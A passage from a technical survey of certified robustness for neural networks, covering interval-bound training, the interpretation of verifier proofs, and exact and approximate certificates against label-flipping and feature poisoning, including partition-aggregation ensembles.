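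Training with interval bounds reverses much of this. For linear networks and under some technical conditions, Mao and colleagues prove that a small training step that reduces the extra loss from the interval boxes does not reduce tightness. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a trained four-layer convolutional network, with accuracies as percentages. COLT combines adversarial and certified training without interval bounds, IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates small boxes chosen by an attack.

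| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

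These figures show that comparing the networks by interval bounds would be misleading. If the PGD and IBP networks had the same true radius at some input, interval bounds would certify a radius several hundred times smaller for the PGD network at the 2/255 setting. Mao and colleagues instead certified their networks with a strong branch-and-bound verifier, and took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, so high tightness is not necessary for certified robustness if the verifier is good enough. At 8/255, the two networks with the highest tightness have the highest certified accuracy but the lowest ordinary accuracy.

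An experiment with SABR shows the trade-off within one method. Mao and colleagues gradually shrank the boxes that SABR propagates, from the whole perturbation set towards single points. Tightness fell sharply, and both ordinary and certified accuracy improved until the boxes had 40% of the full radius, where tightness dropped below 0.5.

The effects of width and depth also change after training. With interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then declined. Tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers and rose again in deeper networks, which suggests that training had to restrict the weights of deeper networks more. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising certified accuracy, but by less and less.

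Mao and colleagues also trained wider versions of this network in eleven combinations of dataset, budget and training method. Certified accuracy on test images rose in ten of them. The largest gain from doubling the width was 1.16 points, from 60.87% to 62.03%, for IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On MNIST, quadrupling the width gained between 0.09 and 0.47 points. Certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although they describe the improvement as holding in all settings. The smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance in training. Mao and colleagues note that several years of progress in training methods produced gains of similar size.

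Width helps partly because narrow layers can enlarge boxes. Suppose the data have many input dimensions but vary in only 100 directions. A linear layer with 100 neurons can keep all the information, and a second layer can restore every data point exactly. But if the directions are randomly oriented, even the smallest box containing the outputs for an input box has a radius about 8 times as large as the input box's, and interval propagation gives one about 64 times as large. If the middle layer is as wide as the input, it can pass each value through unchanged, so the box does not grow.

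This explanation is about interval bounds, so it gives no reason to expect wide networks to be more robust under other kinds of training. Mao and colleagues cite a study by Boxi Wu and others, which found that greater width improved ordinary accuracy but made adversarially trained networks less stable under perturbation. The evidence therefore supports using wide networks of moderate depth only for interval-based training.

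### What the proofs rely on

In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) examine the proofs themselves to find out which parts of an image they depend on, whereas certified accuracy records only whether each proof succeeds. A verifier calculates a range for every neuron in the last hidden layer, which Banerjee and colleagues call a proof feature. There may be a thousand proof features, so the researchers search for a small subset that is still enough to prove robustness.

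The search first ranks the features by the size of each neuron's weight in the score gap, multiplied by the largest absolute value in the feature's range. It then keeps the top half, sets the outgoing weights of the other neurons to zero and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the search discards the bottom half. If the proof fails, the search keeps the top half permanently and continues within the bottom half. The number of verifier runs grows logarithmically with the number of neurons.

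For example, suppose the score gap is 2a + b − 0.4c + 0.1d − 0.5, where a lies in [1, 2], b in [0.2, 0.5], and c and d in [0, 1]. The lowest possible gap is 2 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is positive, so the prediction is robust. The priorities of a, b, c and d are 4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Keeping only a and b gives a lower bound of 1.7, and keeping only a gives 1.5, so a alone is enough.

In the example, neuron c counts against the predicted class, so removing it makes the proof easier. The remaining features are enough to prove the pruned network robust, but they do not fully explain how the original network reaches its decision.

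The extracted sets are usually small. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer and a budget of 0.1, the search kept an average of 3.3 features per proof. Ranking features by gradient left 35.8, and ranking them randomly left 162.4. Banerjee and colleagues then calculated how strongly the midpoint of the highest-priority range responds to a change in each pixel's budget, and displayed the results as an image. They counted background pixels as spurious and the object's pixels as meaningful.

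The table combines the researchers' observations of these images, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with counts for MNIST at a budget of 0.02. The verifier was α-CROWN, and the test set had 500 images.

| Training | Images proved | Features kept, on average | What the highest-priority feature responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 459 | 2.0 | Parts of the object, but also background |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 415 | 6.0 | The object, with less background |
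| COLT | 480 | 3.5 | The object, with little background |
| Certified (CROWN-IBP) | 482 | 6.2 | Very little background, but parts of the object are missing too |

Certified training therefore seems to make networks ignore some useful information along with the background. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that interval training restricts the weights and reduces ordinary accuracy. Proofs for networks trained with a larger budget also relied on fewer parts of the image.

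α-CROWN is an incomplete verifier, so its counts of proved images need cautious interpretation. It proved fewer images for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one, probably because its bounds were looser rather than because the network was less robust. The two networks also had different architectures, with 1,000 and 100 neurons in the last hidden layer. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the comparison of proofs on networks with the same architecture and concluded that the differences between proofs come from training.

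Proof features could depend on the verifier, since different verifiers calculate different ranges. Two networks that compute the same function can also have different proofs. When Banerjee and colleagues switched between verifiers, including the exact verifier α,β-CROWN, the highest-priority feature still stayed the same in more than 95% of cases. An earlier preprint with the same title, by Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), compared interval bounds with a tighter relaxation on robustly trained networks. The top feature matched in at least 97.9% of cases and the whole extracted set in 82–97%. These comparisons include only images that both verifiers could certify, so they leave out the cases where the verifiers differ most.

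The judgement about background and object comes from looking at maps for representative images, so it is weaker evidence than the counts. The method also needs a deterministic verifier that can handle the network, which excludes ImageNet classifiers and smoothing certificates. A proof that relies on the background is still valid for every input in the perturbation set. It may indicate that the network will fail when the background changes by more than the budget allows, but the maps do not measure how often that happens.

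## What certificates show about networks trained on poisoned data

A poisoning certificate has to cover every network that training could produce from the data the attacker might supply. The first white-box poisoning certificates for neural networks appeared only in 2024.

### Training inside the attack

Suppose the attacker can flip some of the training labels. Let y be the list of true labels and A(y) the set of lists the attacker could turn it into. To certify the prediction at x, the certifier has to solve

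$$\min_{\tilde{y} \in A(y)} \; \text{margin}_{\theta}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta', \tilde{y}),$$

where the margin is the network's score in favour of its original prediction. If the minimum is positive, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one (here, training) among its constraints. Gosch and colleagues note that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear.

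Trying every possible dataset quickly becomes impractical. With 20 labels and two classes, there are 20 ways to flip one label but 38,760 ways to flip six, and each needs its own training run. An attacker who can alter features has infinitely many datasets to choose from.

The inner problem has no simple solution for an ordinary neural network, because there is no short test of whether a given set of weights is what training would produce. Gosch et al. and Sabanayagam et al. avoid this difficulty by studying very wide networks, for which training becomes equivalent to a much simpler problem.

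### A wide network as a support vector machine

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are from the point of view of training. For inputs i and j, it is

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i), \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j) \rangle\big],$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and the average is over random initial weights. If Q_ij is large, a training step that raises the output at x_j also raises it at x_i. In an ordinary network, this similarity changes during training. In the limit of infinite width it stays constant, and the architecture and inputs then affect training only through Q.

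Yilan Chen and others proved in 2021 that an infinitely wide network trained with a particular loss, the soft-margin loss, gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) with Q as its kernel. An SVM is an older kind of classifier. For classes labelled +1 and −1, it gives each training example i a weight αᵢ and classifies a test input t by the sign of

$$p_t = \sum_i y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti}.$$

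Each training example in effect votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more if it has a large weight and is similar to t. Training chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} y_i y_j \alpha_i \alpha_j Q_{ij} - \sum_i \alpha_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

The constant C limits how much influence any one example can have. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global.

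A small example shows why the certifier must account for retraining. It has three training examples, all labelled +1, and C = 3. Each example has similarity 1 to itself, and the first two have similarity 0.5 to each other and 0 to the third. Training gives them weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1. A test input with similarities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 to the three examples then has a score of 1.33, so its predicted class is +1.

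Now the attacker flips the first label. Training then has to separate two similar examples with opposite labels, which raises both their weights to 2. The score falls to −0.4, and the prediction changes. With the old weights, the score would have fallen only to 0.27, so a certifier that kept them would have issued a false certificate.

### From training to a mixed-integer program

Convex problems like this one come with a set of equations and inequalities, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, that hold at the solutions and nowhere else. Let mᵢ be the classifier's score on training example i multiplied by that example's label. The KKT conditions for the SVM require each example to satisfy one of three descriptions:

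- αᵢ = 0 and mᵢ is at least 1.
- αᵢ lies strictly between 0 and C, and mᵢ is exactly 1.
- αᵢ = C and mᵢ is at most 1.

After the flip, the weights in the example are 2, 2 and 1, all below C = 3. The scores on the training examples are −1, 1 and 1, equal to their labels.

The certifier can therefore use the KKT conditions in place of the requirement that α be the result of training on the chosen labels. This leaves a single problem of choosing labels and weights together to minimise the margin at t, subject to the flip budget and these conditions.

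That problem still contains products of unknowns, such as αᵢỹᵢ, where ỹᵢ is the possibly flipped label. LabelCert, the method of Sabanayagam and colleagues, introduces a new variable zᵢ for this product and adds the linear constraints

$$|z_i| \le \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i - z_i \le C(1 - \tilde{y}_i), \qquad \alpha_i + z_i \le C(1 + \tilde{y}_i).$$

These constraints force zᵢ = αᵢ if ỹᵢ = 1 and zᵢ = −αᵢ if ỹᵢ = −1. The KKT conditions also contain products of two labels and a weight, which LabelCert treats the same way. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 select among the three cases above. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, the kind of problem Tjeng and colleagues used to verify trained networks. It has three 0/1 variables per labelled example, or 60 for 20 labels.

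None of these steps is an approximation, so LabelCert is exact for infinitely wide networks. If it fails to certify a prediction, its solution is a set of label flips that changes the prediction.

Gosch and colleagues' earlier method, QPCert, used the same approach for attacks on features. The labels stay the same, but the attacker can move the features of some examples by up to δ, which changes the kernel. The program then contains products of a weight and a kernel entry, and because both vary continuously, linear constraints cannot express these products exactly. QPCert calculates lower and upper bounds for each kernel entry and requires only that each product lie between the weight times the lower bound and the weight times the upper bound.

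QPCert is incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a prediction that is in fact robust. Changing one example's features changes its similarity to all the others at once, but QPCert lets each similarity vary separately, so it also covers kernels that no attack could produce. Treating the similarities separately also makes QPCert easy to extend to backdoor attacks, where the attacker can alter the test input as well. The only change needed is to widen the limits on that input's similarities.

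### Graph neural networks and their kernels

Both groups tested their methods mainly on graph neural networks. The size of the program depends on the number of labelled examples, and graph tasks often have very few. In a citation graph, for example, only a few papers have topic labels, and the network predicts the topics of the rest from the papers' text and the citations that link them. The architectures differ mainly in how they use a paper's neighbours:

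- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) ignores the graph and uses only the paper's own features.
- A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted average of the neighbours' features in each layer and then applies a ReLU.
- A simplified graph convolutional network (SGC) is a GCN without the ReLU, so it is linear in the features.
- GraphSAGE and GIN add up the neighbours' features instead of averaging them.
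- APPNP processes each paper separately and then spreads the results through the graph in the manner of PageRank, the web-search algorithm.
- GCN Skip-PC and GCN Skip-α add skip connections, which carry information from early in the network directly to later layers.

Each architecture has its own formula for Q, and the rest of the program stays the same. Let X be the matrix of features and S the normalised matrix of links. Under Gosch and colleagues' formulas for one hidden layer, the kernel of an SGC is 2S²XXᵀ(S²)ᵀ, which compares papers by their features after two rounds of averaging over neighbours. The MLP's kernel depends only on XXᵀ.

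### One wrong label in twenty

Sabanayagam and colleagues used the two largest topics in the citation graph Cora-ML, which together have 1,245 papers and 2,500 links. They labelled ten papers per topic and let the attacker flip one of the 20 labels, which could be a different one for each test paper. Certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the MLP. Since the certificates are exact, the MLP either misclassified the other 77.3% of test papers without an attack or would misclassify them after one well-chosen flip. When the attacker could flip four labels, no prediction of any of these networks was safe.

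Using the graph helps a great deal here, probably because the model can base each prediction on evidence from many papers. But a few wrong labels can still greatly reduce certified accuracy. On Citeseer, a citation graph with six topics and 120 labels, flipping one label reduced it from 66% to 10.7% for a GCN and from 65.3% to 35.3% for an SGC.

The most robust architecture depends on the data. APPNP was the most robust on a two-topic version of Cora-ML, GCN Skip-PC on a two-topic version of Citeseer, and SGC on synthetic graphs of 200 nodes. Within each dataset, the ranking of architectures stayed nearly the same as the number of flips grew.

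### One attack on the whole test set

These results are sample-wise, meaning the attacker can choose different flips for each test input. A developer usually trains a model once, so the attacker has to use the same set of flips for every test input. A collective certificate gives the largest number of predictions that one set of flips can change.

Suppose one test input's prediction depends only on the first training label and another's only on the second. An attacker who can flip one label can change either prediction, so neither has a sample-wise certificate. But the attacker cannot change both, so a collective certificate guarantees that one of them stays the same. To compute the collective certificate for a real test set, LabelCert adds a 0/1 variable for each test input and maximises the number of changed predictions.

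On two-topic Cora-ML with 20% of the labels flipped, sample-wise certificates cover none of the graph networks' predictions, while the collective certificate guarantees that 43.6% of a GCN's predictions stay the same, along with 46.0% of an SGC's and 42.8% of APPNP's. These percentages include wrong predictions that stay wrong, and the certificate doesn't identify which predictions are safe. The collective certificate is therefore useful against an attacker who wants to do general damage, but someone worried about an attack on the prediction for one particular paper still needs a sample-wise certificate.

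The next table gives the collective results for a flip budget of 5%, as percentages of predictions that stay the same.

| Network | Cora-ML, two topics | Citeseer, two topics | Synthetic graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 65.6 | 85.7 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 69.2 | 93.5 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 69.6 | 83.6 |
| GIN | 81.6 | 72.4 | 82.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 75.2 | 85.5 |
| GCN Skip-α | 85.2 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
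| GCN Skip-PC | 84.4 | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 65.2 | 76.1 |

Because the certificates are exact, differences in tightness can't explain these gaps, but chance could. Each figure is an average over five runs, with standard deviations of about 2 to 13 points, and each run on the two citation graphs used only 50 test papers. The MLP clearly does worse on Cora-ML, but most of the differences between graph networks there are small enough to be due to chance.

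Differences in regularisation may also explain some of the gaps between architectures. Sabanayagam and colleagues tuned the regularisation parameter C separately for each architecture, so their rankings compare tuned models. On two-topic Citeseer, they used 0.75 for the GCN but 0.075 for GCN Skip-PC. Gosch and colleagues found on synthetic graphs that C has little effect on accuracy but can strongly affect robustness. Using the same C everywhere would not fully solve the problem, because the kernels also differ in scale.

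### Activation functions and depth

The evidence that linear activations help is stronger, because the GCN and SGC had the same C in some of the comparisons. On the synthetic graphs with 15% of labels flipped, 82.3% of the SGC's predictions were safe, compared with 48.0% of the GCN's. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, with 10% flipped, the SGC had 89.6% and the GCN 42.4%. Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that linear activations are as good as or better than ReLU for this kind of robustness. This is true of the average over flip budgets on the three datasets they ranked, but not of every budget. On the synthetic graphs with 30% flipped, the SGC was 7 points behind the GCN.

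The experiments also covered networks with one, two and four hidden layers. Extra depth made little difference to robustness or reduced it in networks with skip connections, which stop repeated averaging from making all the nodes look alike, even though researchers often recommend these connections for building deeper graph networks. Depth also generally reduced robustness in networks without skip connections, although on Cora-ML a four-layer GCN did better than a one-layer GCN against small numbers of flips.

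### The plateau

The collective certificates also show that, as the attacker's budget grows, the share of safe predictions often falls steeply, stays almost constant, then falls again. Attacks on these networks had not revealed this pattern. The table gives the percentage of safe predictions at each flip budget.

| Network and data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
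| GCN, Polblogs | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
| GCN, Cora-ML (two topics) | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| GCN, Citeseer (two topics) | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| SGC, synthetic | 93.5 | 88.9 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 1.2 |

On Polblogs, raising the budget from 10% to 30% barely helps the attacker. This plateau is weaker on Citeseer and absent for the SGC on synthetic graphs. Sabanayagam and colleagues produced a plateau by adding links to a synthetic graph, and they point out that Polblogs, where the plateau is strongest, has no node features. But graph structure can't be the whole explanation, because an MLP on the synthetic data also had nearly constant robustness between 15% and 20%. They leave the cause open.

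One possible explanation, which they do not test, is that all these tasks have two classes. A moderate number of flips in one direction may make the network predict the same class almost everywhere. This would change the predictions of the other class and leave the rest, perhaps 40–50% of the total, unchanged. To change those too, the attacker would have to reverse the classifier, which takes many more flips.

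### Poisoned features and denser graphs

When the attacker could slightly alter the features of all the labelled papers, certified accuracy under QPCert was also higher for every graph network Gosch and colleagues tested than for the MLP. A certificate that allowed arbitrary changes to those papers would certify nothing in this setting.

Another experiment varied the number of links in synthetic graphs while the attacker controlled the features of up to a fifth of the unlabelled nodes. The budget δ is a fraction of the distance between the average features of the two classes. For a GCN, denser graphs had higher certified accuracy when δ was below about 0.05 and much lower accuracy when it was above. This is probably because each extra link adds evidence about a node's class but also gives altered features another way to reach the node.

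The apparent harm from denser graphs at large budgets is less certain. Gosch and colleagues tested how tight QPCert is by running a gradient attack through the whole training process. The attack and the certificate nearly agreed for small budgets, but the gap between them widened for larger ones, so some of the decline may come from looser bounds on denser graphs. LabelCert does not have this problem, and its results also show that denser graphs help against few label flips but lose their advantage against many. That makes a real effect more likely, although label flips are a different attack.

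Gosch and colleagues suspect that SGC looked especially robust under QPCert partly because the bounds are tighter for linear networks, for which they proved that the limits on each kernel entry are the best possible. GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy of the graph networks in every setting. They link this to adding up neighbours' features instead of averaging them, but differences in how tight the bounds are could also affect this ranking.

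### Limits of width and size

All these results are for networks of infinite width. For a finite network, they hold only with high probability, and only if it is wide enough. The bound on how far a finite network's scores can differ from the infinite network's contains constants that nobody has worked out, and Sabanayagam and colleagues describe finding them as an open problem. Without them, a developer with a network 1,000 neurons wide cannot calculate how large the difference might be or how likely the certificate is to be wrong. Their formula suggests that deeper networks have to be much wider to get the same guarantee.

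The other limit is computation time. For two-topic Cora-ML, a sample-wise certificate took from a few seconds to a few minutes, while a collective one took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases. With all seven topics, exact certification was too slow to be practical. A relaxed version took about 20 minutes per paper, and on Citeseer it gave almost the same results as the exact method.

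Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, removed much of this limit for strongly regularised networks. They prove that if

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C},$$

then every training example gets the weight C whatever the labels are. Retraining no longer changes the weights, so the prediction depends only on the sign of Σᵢ ỹᵢQₜᵢ. For two classes, the best attack is then simply to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one after another, until it changes.

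The three-example network from earlier meets this condition if C is 0.5 instead of 3. Flipping the first label then reduces the score from 0.85 to 0.05, which is still positive, and flipping the third as well reduces it to −0.55. So no single flip changes the prediction, but flipping some pairs does. With C = 3, a single flip was enough to change it.

This method, ScaLabelCert, runs in polynomial time and scales to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. The certified network had a single hidden layer and no non-linear activation. It received image features from a separate network trained without labels, so the certificate covers flipped labels but not altered images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that such a small C may not give the best accuracy, though they found the accuracy competitive.

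### Bounding the weights of a finite network

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, take a different approach that works for networks of any width. Their method tracks, throughout training, an interval for each weight that contains every value the attacker could cause. Each interval starts as a single point, the initial weight. For each batch, the method bounds the gradient over all weights in the current intervals and all permitted changes to up to n examples in the batch, then updates the intervals accordingly. After training, it bounds the network's output over all weights in the final intervals and certifies the prediction if the predicted class always scores highest.

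The method is deterministic and covers changes to features, labels or both, as well as backdoors. With an extra step that limits the size of each example's gradient, it also covers added and removed examples. It typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

The drawback is that the intervals tend to grow even when the attacker does nothing more. Suppose a network has one weight θ, the gradient is θ − 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The distance between two training runs with different starting weights is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. But the interval method combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient, and the highest weight with the lowest gradient, so its interval becomes 1.1 times as wide at each step. If one poisoned batch creates a difference of 0.01, then after 50 clean steps the true difference is about 0.00005, while the interval is about 1.2 wide.

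The method also assumes that the attacker can choose the n worst examples separately for each weight, which no real attack can do. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and that the bounds are weaker for tasks with more than two classes. Wider and deeper networks got weaker guarantees in their experiments, but the bounds are too loose for this to show that such networks are easier to poison.

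The method works better when a developer retrains only part of a network. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the final layers of a retinal scan classifier to recognise an additional disease sign. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of which showed the new sign. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original classifier until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch.

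For label flips on MNIST, the method certified more than randomized smoothing when few labels were flipped, but it never did better than a vote among 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data. That ensemble takes 3,000 times as much storage.

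## How much a certificate gains from knowing the model

Black-box and white-box certificates tend to apply to different systems, so the gain from access to the weights is usually hard to measure. A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data is an exception. If the attacker can only flip training labels, both kinds of certificate apply to the same vote, so the difference between them comes from knowledge of the voters.

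### The black-box certificate

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k partitions that share no examples, train one model on each, and output the class with the most votes. For label flips, they sort the images by pixel values and assign them to partitions in turn, so changing a label never moves an image to another partition. A separate network learns image features from the whole training set without labels, and each model learns from these features and the labels in its own partition. They also fix the random seeds and the order of the training examples, so a model can change only if a label in its own partition changes.

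Suppose the ensemble predicts class A. Let n_c be the number of votes for class c, and let t_c be 1 if a tie between A and c would go to c, and 0 otherwise. The prediction is then safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{c \ne A}\,(n_c + t_c)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

label flips, where the brackets mean rounding down. A flipped label affects one partition and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from A to a rival, A's lead over the rival shrinks by two, which is why the formula divides by two.

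The certificate is deterministic. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists several related schemes, including bagging, which instead trains the voters on randomly sampled subsets and gives probabilistic bounds.

The formula uses only the votes, so its certificate must hold even if a single flip can change any voter's vote, including that of a voter trained on thousands of labels. It can therefore never certify more than k/2 flips, and it reaches that limit only when the vote is unanimous. In the table of Levine and Feizi's results, the median is the number of flips at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

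| Data | Partitions | Limit (k/2) | Median certified flips | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 125 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 485 | 95.62% | 80.77% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 1,500 | 645 | 93.90% | 57.65% |

With 50 or 250 partitions on CIFAR-10, the median certificate is at most one flip below the largest that an ensemble of that size can receive, so we can infer little from it about how many flips the ensembles can actually withstand. Certifying more flips with this formula requires training more voters, each on fewer labels.

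### The attacker's cheapest plan

EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, calculates, for each voter and class, the fewest labels in the voter's partition that an attacker must flip to make that voter predict that class. These counts replace the worst-case assumption that one flip is enough to change any vote. The method then finds the combination of changed votes that alters the ensemble's prediction with the fewest total flips. The certificate is one less than that total.

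If five models vote 4 to 1 for class A over class B, with ties going to A, the black-box formula gives (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which rounds down to a certificate of 1 flip. Suppose the certifier also knows that the four models voting for A take 3, 4, 5 and 7 flips to switch to B. An attacker has to switch two of them, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 flips, so the white-box certificate is 6 flips.

With more than two classes, the attacker may need fewer flips if it splits the vote. Suppose the voters that need 5 and 7 flips to switch to B can each be moved to a third class, C, with a single flip, while every other switch to C takes at least 3. Moving those two voters to C takes 2 flips and leaves A with two votes, C with two and B with one. Switching the easier of A's two remaining voters to B takes another 3 flips. A now has one vote and its rivals have two each, so A loses after 5 flips, and the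 certificate falls from 6 to 4.

To find such plans, the certifier takes each rival class B in turn. Let d be A's lead over B. The lead falls by 2 when a voter switches from A to B, and by 1 when a voter switches from A to a third class or from a third class to B. The attacker wants the fewest flips that reduce the lead by at least d, or at least d + 1 if ties go to A.

This is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with different weights and values to get the best total. Knapsack problems can take very long to solve, but here each voter contributes only 0, 1 or 2, so a program can go through the voters one by one and record the lowest weight needed to reach each total. For each rival class, the time grows with the square of the number of voters, whereas trying every combination of votes would take exponential time.

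The calculation only requires B to overtake A, although B must also beat every other class to win. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this shortcut does not change the certificate. If a class C finishes ahead of both, the ensemble's answer has still changed, and the same plan counts in the calculation for C.

### How many flips a voter needs

Computing the per-voter numbers is the difficult part. LabelCert, Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact method from the previous section, is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples, but one tenth of CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore use ScaLabelCert, their fast method for strongly regularised wide networks, in which every training example has the same weight.

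With more than two classes, the score of each class is the sum of the test input's similarities to the training examples that have that label. For example, suppose a voter's training examples have these similarities to the test input:

| Label | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The voter chooses A, which is 2.5 ahead of B. Relabelling an example from A to B reduces this gap by twice the example's similarity, because A loses that similarity and B gains it. Relabelling the C example as B reduces the gap by 0.9. The largest reductions available to the attacker are 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The first two add up to 2.2, which is not enough, and the third brings the total to 3.1. Switching this voter to B therefore takes at least 3 flips, since no other choice of flips reduces the gap faster.

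In this example B also ends up ahead of C, but in general a third class may still have the highest score. Finding the minimum number of label flips that moves a voter to one particular class is NP-hard, so the method bounds it instead. The number needed for B to overtake A is a lower bound. For an upper bound, the method keeps flipping labels until B has the highest score. The lower bounds for all the voters give a valid ensemble certificate, and the upper bounds show how much larger the exact certificate could be. In the main experiments the two results nearly coincide. For a single network without a vote, the certificate is exact, by the earlier argument about third classes.

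ScaLabelCert also works for wide networks trained with a regularised squared-error loss, a method equivalent to kernel regression. Each training example's influence on the prediction for the test input then depends on the images and the regularisation strength λ, but not on the labels. Greedy flipping therefore works for any λ. Strong regularisation still matters for the results because it makes the prediction depend less on a few labels.

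### The measured gain

These regression networks produced the largest gains. The table compares Mohgaonkar and colleagues' median certified flips under strong regularisation (λ = 100 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST) with the maximum that the black-box formula could certify for any ensemble of the same size.

| Data | Partitions | Labels per voter | Black-box limit | White-box median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
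| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 5,000 | 6 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 600 | 82 |

Mohgaonkar and colleagues highlight that 10 partitions with white-box information certify 26.5% more flips on CIFAR-10 than 1,000 partitions do. That figure compares two different ensembles. For the same ten voters, the white-box median is more than 40 times the highest possible black-box certificate, and for the twelve MNIST voters it is almost 60 times as high. These ratios show more directly how much a certificate gains from knowing the model, but they are large partly because the black-box formula is weakest with few voters.

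The gain disappears as the number of partitions grows. Each voter then has fewer labels, so each label has more influence, until one flip is enough to turn the voters that matter and the two certificates are the same. In the extreme case, a binary MNIST experiment, Levine and Feizi sorted images of 1s and 7s into two clusters without using labels and gave each of 13,007 voters a single labelled image, which in effect determined which cluster was which digit. Flipping a voter's only label always reverses its vote, so white-box information could not have improved the certificate. The certificate covered 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels, for every correctly classified image, and accuracy was 95.5%.

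The gain also depends on how strongly the voters are regularised. With weak regularisation (λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10), a few flips can change the vote of even a voter with a large partition, so the white-box certificate was little better than the black-box one. In this case the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. For networks equivalent to a strongly regularised SVM, the CIFAR-10 median stayed roughly constant as partitions were added, until the two certificates became equal.

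Using white-box information takes more computation. On CIFAR-10, the white-box certificate took about 5 seconds per image on average with 50 partitions and just under 2 minutes with 500, while the black-box certificate only requires counting the votes.

### One model or many

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that single models had significantly higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same kind of model, across several datasets and types of model. On the 1-versus-7 task, a single regression network still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble, with ten voters, had fallen to zero. In a workshop poster on the same research, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) add that the single SVM-type network on CIFAR-10 was more robust than any of its ensembles.

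They do not explain why this happens, but a simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose an attacker has to flip 1% of a model's labels to change its prediction, however many labels it has. For a single model trained on 50,000 labels, that is 500 flips. If the labels are split equally among ten voters that all agree, the attacker needs 50 flips per voter but has to change only six votes, for a total of 300 flips. With 100 voters, the attacker has to change 51 votes at 5 flips each, or 255 flips in total. Dividing the data almost halves the number of flips needed because the attacker can ignore nearly half the partitions. In practice, some voters are also weaker than others, and the attacker can target the weakest ones.

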